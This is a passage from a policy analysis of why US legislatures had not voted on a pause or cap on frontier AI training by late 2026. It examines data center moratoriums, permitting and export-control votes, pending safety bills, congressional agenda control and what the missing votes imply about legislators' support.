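On final passage, 246 legislators voted for these two bills, more than three times as many as voted for California's SB 1047. One can fairly argue that these 246 supported slowing AI, because the bills would have blocked sites suitable for training and the members knew what data centers are for. Some probably did want to slow AI, and these were the only bills before them that might have done so.

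The lawmakers mostly gave reasons other than slowing AI. Sachs spoke of ratepayers, the electric grid and the environment. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Send Hochul One-Year Ban on New Data Centers* (2026) reports that lawmakers there cited voters' worries about utility bills ahead of the November elections. Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the Senate bill, said in a statement carried by EIN Presswire's *First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* that technology should not "pollute our water, strain our energy grid, or drive up our utility bills".

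Opponents of data center restrictions sometimes linked them to AI. Tony McDonald, the developer of the Jay project, told NEPM that part of his critics' fear "is fear of AI". He had an interest in making their objections sound irrational, but he had also spent months listening to them. WXXI News' *Legislature OKs moratorium on new, large data centers* (2026) quotes Josh Jensen, a Republican member of New York's Assembly, warning that the bill would tell the world to "build that future someplace else". His warning is about the bill's effect and does not show that its supporters wanted that effect.

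New York's bill would let a data center go ahead after the pause if it paid its costs, held a public hearing and met the energy rules. Andrea Stewart-Cousins, who leads the Senate majority, said data centers would not "go away" and that she wanted a say in how they operate. A legislator who wanted less AI training would have little reason to be satisfied with a larger data center that ran on wind power. The data center bills look much more like energy and land-use laws than attempts to slow AI, even if some supporters had both aims.

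### Local bans and the November elections

Voters in eight Maine towns approved data center bans on 3 November 2026 (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*). North Berwick's ban is permanent. Residents of Monterey Park, California, had already voted overwhelmingly for a permanent ban in June, apparently the first vote of its kind in the country (Route Fifty, 2026, *Data center moratoriums gain ground in states and cities*).

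These figures are not comparable with the March claim by Sanders's office that more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums. The office counted local moratoriums however they were adopted. If Monterey Park's was the first popular vote of its kind, town boards and councils must have adopted most of the earlier ones. O'Connor's eight are the results of popular votes in one state on one day. Adding the numbers would not give a national total of ballot measures, and a town that replaced a temporary moratorium with a permanent ban could appear in both counts.

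The most common complaints were local. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) lists electricity bills, water use and noise. TAG24's *New York state legislature passes one-year data center moratorium* reports that a Quinnipiac University poll earlier in the year found that 65% of Americans opposed having a data center built in their own community. Many of those people might accept one elsewhere, in which case the same model would still be trained.

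Dover-Foxcroft, a conservative town in Maine, is a harder case. In September, O'Connor (2026) reported in *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* that the town was considering a six-month ban, even though a data center was unlikely to be built there. People who vote against data centers that nobody plans to build nearby may be objecting more generally to technology companies or AI. They may also be taking an easy precaution after reading about other towns that acted too late. A vote on a question that asks only about data centers would not show which reason they had.

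The elections also changed how members of Congress talked. KSL (2026) reports that anger over data centers and electricity prices helped elect a wave of Democrats who pledged to clamp down on them. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) calls the result a "stunning rebuke" of data center construction. Neither source reports a mandate to limit AI training.

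### The permitting law that followed

Within a month of the elections, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a law of more than 400 pages on permits for energy and infrastructure. It makes data centers, and the power plants and transmission lines they need, easier to approve, but it also makes data centers pay more for their electricity supply.

The first effect comes mainly from deadlines. According to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*, federal agencies usually have 120 days to decide on a project after completing its environmental review, and opponents have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits. WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026) lists data centers and gas-fired power plants among the projects that benefit.

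The bill requires federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. Edwards reports that the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, estimated that data centers would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. The increase averages about $3.5 billion a year across the whole industry. It could make some projects unprofitable, but for a company spending tens of billions of dollars on construction, faster access to power may well be worth more than the added cost.

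The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on 19 November. It had earlier voted 70–27 to limit debate and 69–27 for a package of changes negotiated by the bill's managers, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). Among other things, the package requires agencies to make data center permits public. The Senate adopted no other amendments, and KSL reports that no amendments from rank-and-file members made it into the bill.

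One of the amendments that never reached a vote, offered by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, would have banned data centers on public lands. The senators managing the debate left it off their list of possible votes. Developers had proposed at least 17 data center campuses on public lands, according to *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026), written for a conservation group.

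The Senate usually schedules amendment votes through a time agreement, which needs every senator's consent. Wyden could therefore block the list of amendments but not add to it. He and fellow Oregon Democrat Jeff Merkley objected, and the agreement failed. Wyden said Republicans were "blocking a vote" (Common Dreams, 2026). Holland & Knight notes that the objection also blocked a further set of changes, including one that would have tightened an exemption from the rules on data center costs. The Senate then passed the bill without either.

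A vote on Wyden's amendment would have shown how senators felt about building on public land. Developers could still have built on private land, so even a majority for the ban would have been weak evidence of support for slowing AI. The amendment is more useful as an example of a proposal that reached the Senate floor but left no record of who supported it.

The House allowed no changes either. Its Rules Committee voted down every amendment offered there, then sent the bill to the floor by 8 votes to 5 (Neenan, 2026, *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*). The House voted 213 to 210 to take up the bill and passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December (Lott, 2026, *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over*). President Trump signed it two days later (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*).

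A yes vote on the bill was not necessarily a vote for faster AI, because supporters had different reasons for backing it. Some connected it to AI. Groetzinger reports that Senator Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma warned that without it the country's leadership in data centers and AI would "follow them right out the door", and that Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky warned against local moratoriums. Representative Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts supported the bill because it would make data centers pay for extra electricity capacity and help clean energy.

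The reasons for voting no were just as mixed. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts objected partly to easier permits for data centers. Senator Alex Padilla of California objected to the law's effect on tribes and on his state. Most of the 11 House Republicans who voted no were worried about property rights, according to Lott. The law will probably increase the supply of power for training, but the vote does not show how members would vote on a pause.

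### Votes to limit other countries' chips

Congress has also voted on limiting foreign access to advanced chips, mainly China's. In October 2025, the Senate voted 77–20 for its version of the annual defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries, but Congress dropped it from the final law. In January 2026, the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign customers who use controlled chips over the internet.

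The House vote better shows what members thought about chips, because the Senate was voting on an entire defence budget. The House voted to restrict computing power, and its bill could slow frontier training in China if it became law. But it would not stop an American developer from training any model. The GAIN AI Act might even have sped up American training by giving domestic buyers first claim on scarce chips.

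Supporters of a pause have reason to want export controls, because a domestic halt would achieve less if developers elsewhere could buy the same hardware. S. 4214 combines a domestic halt with export controls for that reason. But export controls alone also suit people who want the United States to train larger models sooner than China. A member of Congress could vote for every export control and still oppose any domestic limit, so these votes should not count as support for slowing AI in general.

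### Laws that protect computing

Montana's legislature has voted directly on government limits on computing, making them harder to impose. Its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, links the private ownership and use of computing resources to the rights to property and free expression. If the state restricts the lawful use of those resources, it must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest.

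A cap on training compute would have difficulty passing that test. A developer could argue that safety tests or a deployment gate would protect the public with less interference, and the state would have to explain why they would not. A later Montana legislature could still allow a cap by repealing the act or writing an exception, and the act could not block a federal cap.

This vote is more direct evidence of attitudes to restraint than the votes on data centers, because the text concerns limits on computing itself. But it does not prove that its supporters had considered a pause on frontier training. Some may have been thinking of people's own computers or cryptocurrency mining, and few frontier developers would have had plans that depended on Montana.

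The act also separates two questions that the data center votes combine: whether to control nuisances from data centers and whether to limit AI training. It lists controlling those nuisances among the public interests that can justify a restriction. A Montana legislator could therefore support action against a noisy or polluting data center while opposing any limit on the size of the models its owner trains there.

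## Why has no pause or cap come to a vote?

Almost no one had proposed a pause to a legislature before September 2026. The one federal bill that would clearly impose a pause, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, dates from that month, and there is no sign of a state equivalent. It then faced Republican congressional leaders who opposed a moratorium, had the president's backing, and were not bringing even much milder AI safety bills to the floor.

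### Who decides what gets a vote

Republicans held both chambers of Congress in 2026, so they chose the committee chairs and set the floor schedule. House Speaker Mike Johnson told Fox Business Network on 28 September that "We do not need a moratorium" because "we'll lose the race to China", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. After lunch with AI executives at the White House the next day, he promised to "keep steady hands at the wheel" but committed to no legislation, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports.

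House members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign. Democrats were in the minority, so even if all of them had wanted a vote on a pause, they would have needed Republican signatures.

The leaders also left other AI bills without a floor vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved eleven bills in July, on subjects such as research funding and teacher training, and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," said Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. Congress has also been slow to act on technology bills in general. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) gives the example of a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety that has repeatedly stalled.

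The breadth of the Sanders and Casar bill probably made it harder to advance. The eleven bills began as part of one long draft, which its drafters split up because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. A bill that creates a department, sets prison terms and directs export controls would face much the same problem.

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a markup on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). His committee also held Sanders's bill to halt data center construction.

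### One senator's objection

On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans, report incidents, and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner needed unanimous consent, so the request failed when Cruz objected.

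Roll Call reports that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. But he was negotiating his own bill that might let the government block unsafe releases, so he may not have opposed every form of restraint.

The 45-day rule would restrain the release of models rather than their training. A developer with the 100,000-chip cluster could finish a 29-day run and be halfway through another while the board was still examining the previous model. The board's standards might reach further if the text let the board set rules for training.

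Two weeks earlier, Rand Paul of Kentucky had stopped a bill from fellow Republican John Kennedy in the same way. Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a "kill switch" in advanced models but let companies decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul worried about the effect on search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause more delay.

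Such an objection only blocks a shortcut. Leaders can still bring the bill up in the normal way, but this may take days of floor time they would rather use for something else. One determined opponent can therefore often stop a minor bill. In an exchange from April 2026 reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), a senator complained that Paul alone was holding up a "Spy Fridge" bill that the other 99 supported. The senator responded by holding up one of Paul's bills to make him give way.

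This mechanism explains what happened to Warner's and Kennedy's bills, but not why a pause has not come to a vote, because there is no report that anyone asked for unanimous consent to pass a pause bill. Sanders could have asked. The request would almost certainly have failed, but an opponent would have had to object in public.

### The milder bills

Members who wanted to act on AI safety in 2026 had several alternatives to a pause.

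| Proposal | Strongest power | Could it restrain training? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce secretary may suspend a developer's work on a model | Yes, for one developer at a time | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with 11 co-sponsors in mid-November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary may order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Unclear; depends on whether a shutdown includes training | Sponsor still planned to push for it in mid-November |
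| AI Safety Board bill | Board sets enforceable standards | Perhaps, through its standards | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers must build in a shutdown | No | Paul blocked it on 16 September |
| Draft by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Government may block an unsafe release | Not through that power | Talks at a standstill on 29 September; no sign of a markup since |

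Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu. A power that starts only after an incident would come too late to slow training in general, though it might stop further work on the model involved.

The Senate talks looked more promising. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working with Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Gold's sources for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) thought theirs was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Stan, citing Reuters, describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, allow certain releases to be blocked, and let companies challenge those decisions in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. It essentially restricted releases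 rather than training, so a company could have kept training while it challenged a decision to block a release.

The negotiators had no agreement by the end of September. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Competition from these milder bills does little by itself to explain why no pause has come to a vote. The bills took up negotiators' time and gave members an easier way to show concern. But none of them took up much floor time, and the Republicans who led the work would probably not have turned to a pause if the bills had not existed.

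### What the FRONTIER Act could stop

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. There is no report of a hearing by the end of November.

The emergency power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stronger than the bill's emphasis on audits suggests. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too close. This provisional order could last up to 45 days, longer than the 29-day run, and during that time courts could lift it only on constitutional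 grounds. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time.

The penalty is up to $10 million a day. A company that defied an order for the whole 29-day run could owe $290 million, about twice the $139 million cost of the run. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

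The test for an order may also be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Much like the state acts, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the test requires the risk to be present but doesn't require the disaster to be near. A secretary could argue that a model able to give expert help with a biological weapon meets the test as soon as it exists. The developer would answer that "imminent" must mean more than that, and a court might agree.

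Even on the broader reading, the bill does not authorize a general pause, because each order must name a developer and the models it covers. A secretary who wanted to stop five leading companies would need five separate findings. The argument about half-trained models would also arise, because the bill defines a frontier model in nearly the same way as the state acts. How strong the power was in practice would depend heavily on who was secretary.

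The bill would authorise these emergency orders, but it would also make them the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The audit provisions go further than Illinois's. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures were adequate, not just whether they had followed their own plan. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. The attorney general could also ask a court to make a large developer comply with its published safety framework. A court could thus order a company that had promised to halt training to do so, whereas the state frontier acts provide only for fines.

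Section 9(b) would override state rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The audit category includes any approval required as a condition of training, so a state halt imposed through licensing might well fall within it. A simple compute cap does not fit any of the three categories, although a developer could still argue that the federal scheme left no room for it. The bill's earlier discussion draft was broader. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and this would plainly have covered a state pause.

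Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a summary Trahan published on 19 November, the bill would not override state laws that are more protective. The July text has no such exception, so the sponsors would have to amend it to match the summary.

### Opposition from the White House

On 29 September Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI*. Two weeks earlier, he had dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". AP said that he was leading the opposition to calls for more oversight and that Johnson had largely deferred to the White House.

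The administration preferred voluntary arrangements. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asked developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Developers could decline, so the order did not create a licensing requirement. The accord that Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Roll Call reports that it also said "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Outside the White House that day, Johnson praised the industry's principles instead of describing a bill he would support.

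The administration sometimes restricted models itself. In June it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public access, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. It lifted the export controls by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. The White House was evidently willing to block a release when it saw a reason to, but it did not want a law that bound it or the companies in advance.

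The White House also opposed AI legislation at the state level. Utah's HB 286, a transparency bill from Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, as well as child protection plans for popular chatbots, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A state House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, a White House office wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate.

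The letter probably helped defeat the bill, though bills often fail in the second chamber for other reasons. The White House fought hard against a reporting requirement in a Republican state, so the sponsor of a pause could expect stronger opposition. Despite the letter, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

White House pressure seems to have mattered most where Republicans were in charge. Maui Now reports that a December 2025 executive order threatened to withhold federal funds from states over their AI laws. Illinois and California, both controlled by Democrats, still enacted new AI laws in 2026. Neither legislature is known to have considered a pause, so White House pressure cannot fully explain the absence of a vote there.

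Chambers often vote on bills that have no chance of becoming law, so a veto threat does not explain why Congress has not voted on a pause or cap. Leaders even schedule votes on proposals they oppose, to embarrass the other party. In 2019 Senate Republicans forced a vote on the Green New Deal, a Democratic climate plan, and most Democrats avoided taking a side by voting "present". Republicans could have done the same with the Sanders bill before the 2026 midterms. They may have thought the vote would divide their own members, or that voters worried about AI would punish Republicans rather than Democrats.

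### China and the industry

The race with China was the most common argument against regulation. Johnson used it against a moratorium, and Cruz used it against Warner's much weaker bill. Trump said there would be no "second place". It is a credible reason for Republican leaders to refuse a vote, and it applies more strongly to a domestic pause than to a transparency rule, because a pause would directly give up time.

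The argument did not always prevail, since the June export controls took two leading American models offline. It also explains little about the lack of state votes before 2026, because legislators who feared China's progress could have voted against a pause only if someone had proposed one.

The industry's influence is harder to judge, partly because the companies disagreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lobbied Congress in June for federal rules that included mandatory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. In September he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI called for more government oversight. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger. Companies had long wanted a federal override of state laws, but Congress had not passed one by November 2026, so lobbyists probably did not control the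 agenda.

Campaign money may have discouraged legislators from filing bills at all. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Any legislator thinking of proposing a pause would have noticed. But the fund did not exist for the first two years after the 2023 letter, when nobody is known to have filed a pause bill either. And sponsoring frontier legislation did not prevent Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047, from winning a seat in Congress in November 2026.

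### Doubts about state power

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have long inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily. A state that banned training inside its borders would have a fairly good defence, especially if the ban applied equally to local and outside companies. A state that banned the sale of models trained elsewhere above a cap would have a weaker defence, but it might still win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule against selling pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

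There is little evidence that these doubts kept a pause off any state's agenda. New York and Illinois both require a filing as a condition of developing frontier models in the state. SB 1047 would have set conditions on training in California.

The practical problem seems more serious than the legal one. A developer can train a model in one state and sell it in all fifty, so a state that banned training would lose the data centers without necessarily slowing the model's development. A rule on deployment would do more to reduce risk within the state, because it applies to any company that wants customers there. That may be why California and New York chose release bans, but no legislator is on record as giving that reason.

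### Timing

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September, six weeks before the midterm elections. A week earlier, Everett and Gold (2026) had described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. According to The Standard's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*, the House then recessed until early November, although some Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the recess until members passed AI safeguards. That left perhaps six working weeks before the end of the year, and very few bills get a vote that quickly.

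Senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting law, in the same month, September, and Trump signed it in early December. But the groundwork had started long before. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, counted 18 hearings and 81 witnesses on permitting in this Congress, in the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing*. The bill also had support from leaders in both parties. Its quick passage shows that the calendar is an obstacle only for proposals that lack groundwork and support, as the pause did.

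Partisan timing delayed the milder bills too. Republican leaders were willing to let AI legislation wait, and so were many Democrats. Semafor reports that in June many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more say over the legislation.

### What the evidence supports, and what changes in January 2027

The lack of a bill is the best-supported explanation for the period from 2023 to September 2026, and for the states throughout. It is incomplete, because the record is inconclusive about why legislators did not file one. They may have feared the industry, feared losing to China, or believed that a pause was a bad or hopeless idea.

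Control of the agenda, backed by the White House, best explains why Congress held no vote after September. Johnson rejected a moratorium outright, and the people who controlled the committees and floor had not yet allowed a vote on far weaker rules. The short calendar would probably have prevented a vote on final passage anyway. Doubts about state power are the explanation with the least evidence.

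Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027. New chairs will decide which bills get hearings and markups, and Johnson will lose control of the House floor. Any bill in the table that has not passed before then will lapse.

Some of the new members want more than audits. Crowell & Moring report that William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from the same state, wants to ban superintelligence and AI that designs more capable AI. Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders and Casar bill, plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place. Depending on its wording, the bill could amount to a moratorium on training one kind of model.

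Most of the senior Democrats who have published plans prefer rules milder than a pause or cap. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so in line to chair it, has proposed a framework centred on incident reporting. Warner has proposed testing and verification, and Wiener has proposed safety standards that are independently verified.

Passing a pause will remain very difficult. In the Senate it would need 60 votes to end debate, and Trump could veto it. A vote in a House committee, or on an amendment there, is much easier to get, because a simple majority is enough and the majority's leaders can arrange it. If Democratic chairs also decline to schedule one, Republican control will no longer explain the lack of a vote.

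## What does the absence of a vote show about support for restraint?

The absence of a vote is weak evidence that legislators oppose a pause. Most bills never get a vote, and no federal bill that clearly imposed a pause existed before September 2026. Members' public statements are better evidence. They show firm support from a small group, mostly Democrats, and firm opposition from Republican leaders. Most members have not committed themselves.

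### What a vote for transparency reveals

Legislators have repeatedly voted for transparency rules, but each vote was a choice between a transparency bill and leaving the law as it was. They never had the option of voting for a pause, so these votes don't show that they oppose one.

Suppose three legislators rank the options differently:

| Legislator | Likes best | Would accept | Likes least | Vote on a transparency bill |
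|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pause | Transparency rule | No new law | Yes |
| B | Transparency rule | Pause | No new law | Yes |
| C | Transparency rule | No new law | Pause | Yes |

All three vote for the transparency bill, so the roll call doesn't show which of them support a pause. A and B would vote for a pause if the alternative were no new law, but only A would if the alternative were a transparency rule. Even the result of a real vote on a pause would therefore depend on what members expected to get if it failed.

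Recorded votes are also a biased sample of the questions a legislature could decide. Leaders prefer to schedule bills that unite their party, and sponsors often negotiate away the contested parts beforehand. For example, the New York Senate's near-unanimous vote for the RAISE Act is no evidence of support for the pre-training duty, which the sponsors had already removed.

### Whose preferences keep a bill off the floor

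In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins argue that the majority party has controlled the agenda of the US House since 1890 and uses this control to keep out bills it dislikes. They quote Speaker Dennis Hastert, who said in 2003 that he was uncomfortable scheduling controversial legislation "unless I know we have the votes on our side first".

If the theory is right, the absence of a vote is evidence about the views of the majority party's members rather than the whole chamber. The 2024 elections gave Republicans 220 House seats and Democrats 215. If every Democrat and 100 Republicans had favoured a pause, it would have had 315 supporters, or 72% of the House. Most Republicans would still have opposed it, so the theory predicts no vote. Actual support is surely far lower, but the absence of a vote does not by itself rule out support at that level.

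Blocking a bill can put the House majority under intense public pressure. Cox and McCubbins give the example of a bill pushed by a president from the other party. Supporters of a pause had no such help in 2026, because the president opposed them too.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Bills rarely pass the House against the wishes of most majority-party members, which Cox and McCubbins take as a sign of agenda control. Political scientists call such a passage a "roll". *Parties, agendas, and roll rates* replies that rolls are about as rare as chance alone would make them. Cox and McCubbins later joined Thad Kousser to study state legislatures where agenda powers changed but the membership mostly did not. They found an effect, though not a massive one, according to notes on adambrown.info. The dispute matters less for the pause, since Speaker Mike Johnson said publicly that he opposed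 a moratorium.

The theory also fits some states better than others. Shor and Kistner found that Republican majorities in state legislatures were rolled four times as often as Democratic ones. Democratic leaders may control the floor more tightly, or their members may agree more often. If tighter control is the reason, the absence of a vote in California, New York or Illinois is even weaker evidence of individual members' views.

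In the states, however, leaders apparently had no pause bill to block. The older idea of "nondecision-making" may apply better there. Since the early 1960s, some political scientists have argued that influential people also exercise power by limiting public decisions to safe subjects. A legislator who expects donors or party leaders to punish them for a pause bill may never file one. But a legislature where nobody wanted a pause would also have no pause bill. To distinguish the two situations, a researcher would need evidence that someone had considered filing such a bill and then held back, and no such case is on record.

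A third account is that members of Congress avoid a vote for electoral reasons. David Mayhew, a political scientist, argued in 1974 that members gain by taking positions that voters like, whether or not anything passes. That gives them reason to avoid a vote that would anger one group of supporters whichever way they voted. A vote on a pause could force a Democrat to choose between voters who fear AI and unions that want data center construction jobs. Members on both sides might be content never to vote on a pause.

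### How far a missing vote should change an estimate

Members introduce well over 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress. As a rough guide, fewer than a tenth get a floor vote, even a voice vote. The share of distinct proposals that reach the floor is somewhat higher, because many bills are duplicates and leaders often fold one bill into another. Even so, most bills never get a floor vote, including many that most members would support.

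Bayes' rule shows how much to learn from such an unsurprising event. It starts with a prior, the probability one gave a claim before seeing the evidence, and adjusts it by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of opinion in Congress.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a majority of a chamber supports a pause. Suppose also that a pause bill would go without a vote 90% of the time if a majority supported it, and 98% of the time if a majority opposed it. In 1,000 imaginary chambers:

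- A majority supports the pause in 300, and 270 of those hold no vote.
- A majority opposes it in 700, and 686 of those hold no vote.
- Of the 956 chambers with no vote, 270 have a majority in favour, which is about 28%.

The missing vote lowers the estimate by only two percentage points. Other circumstances would change it more:

| What happened | Chance of this if a majority supports a pause | Chance if a majority opposes it | Revised chance of majority support |
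|---|---|---|---|
| No vote in the ten weeks after introduction | 99% | 99.9% | 30% |
| No vote in one Congress | 90% | 98% | 28% |
| No vote in three Congresses | 73% | 94% | 25% |
| Leaders who favour a pause refuse a vote | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Leaders who oppose a pause refuse a vote | 80% | 60% | 36% |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was about ten weeks old at the end of November 2026, so the top row fits it best, and the estimate barely changes. The row for three Congresses assumes that each one is an independent test. Repeated inaction would add less evidence if the same hostile leaders ran all three, and more if the sponsors pressed harder each time and had friendly committee chairs.

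In this example, a refusal by leaders who oppose a pause raises the estimate, because leaders have more reason to refuse a vote if they fear that the proposal might pass. If they are sure it will fail, they can use a vote to embarrass its supporters, as with the Green New Deal. On different assumptions the refusal could mean nothing, for example if these leaders never schedule the other party's bills. Democratic leaders who say they favour a pause will be easier to interpret after January 2027. If they also refuse a vote, the most likely reason is that they don't have enough votes.

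### What legislators have said and signed

The number of cosponsors is a minimum count of a bill's supporters, since many members who would vote for a bill never sign on to it. By mid-November only 12 of the House's 435 members had signed on to the FRONTIER Act, even though its main sponsor had hoped for a floor vote that year. The lack of Senate cosponsors for Bernie Sanders's data center bill is stronger evidence of reluctance, because his Democratic colleagues could easily have signed on if they liked the idea.

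Some of them openly disliked the construction moratorium. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First" and that Mark Warner of Virginia also criticised it. Warner later proposed the AI Safety Board, so he looks something like legislator C, at least on data centers.

Possible presidential candidates were more cautious. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (August 2026) described several as reluctant to back a moratorium but keen to seem tough on data centers. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona opposed building data centers in communities that did not want them. The offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey pointed instead to a milder data center bill. Mayhew's account would predict this kind of behaviour when voters are worried but the party is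 divided.

By September, Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. He also asked for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. He might vote for a training moratorium, but his statements are also consistent with supporting only a rule on releases.

Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was much clearer, writing in November that a pause on advanced AI development, along with regulation and a ban on superintelligence, should be "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1", according to The Standard. She was already one of the House bill's original sponsors, so her statement shows that at least one supporter wants early action but doesn't add to the number of known supporters.

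The new members are harder to count. According to Crowell & Moring, William Lawrence, the Michigan representative-elect who called for a pause, built his campaign around opposition to local data centers. His position is fairly clear, but his victory is poor evidence that his voters share it. Axios reports that the Republican nominee in Michigan's Senate race, Mike Rogers, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. He lost to Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence, so voters who wanted some kind of restraint could have chosen either man.

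*Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, after the election, and that he plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027. His speech doesn't show how other members would vote. No published survey appears to have asked legislators privately how they would vote on a training pause, so we can only guess at most members' views.

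### How the wording of a poll changes the answer

Pollsters have asked the public much more directly. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a survey by a group that favours AI regulation. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) covers an earlier survey. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports on a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Common Dreams also covered a Politico poll.

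| Poll | Respondents | Question | For the pause or ban | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
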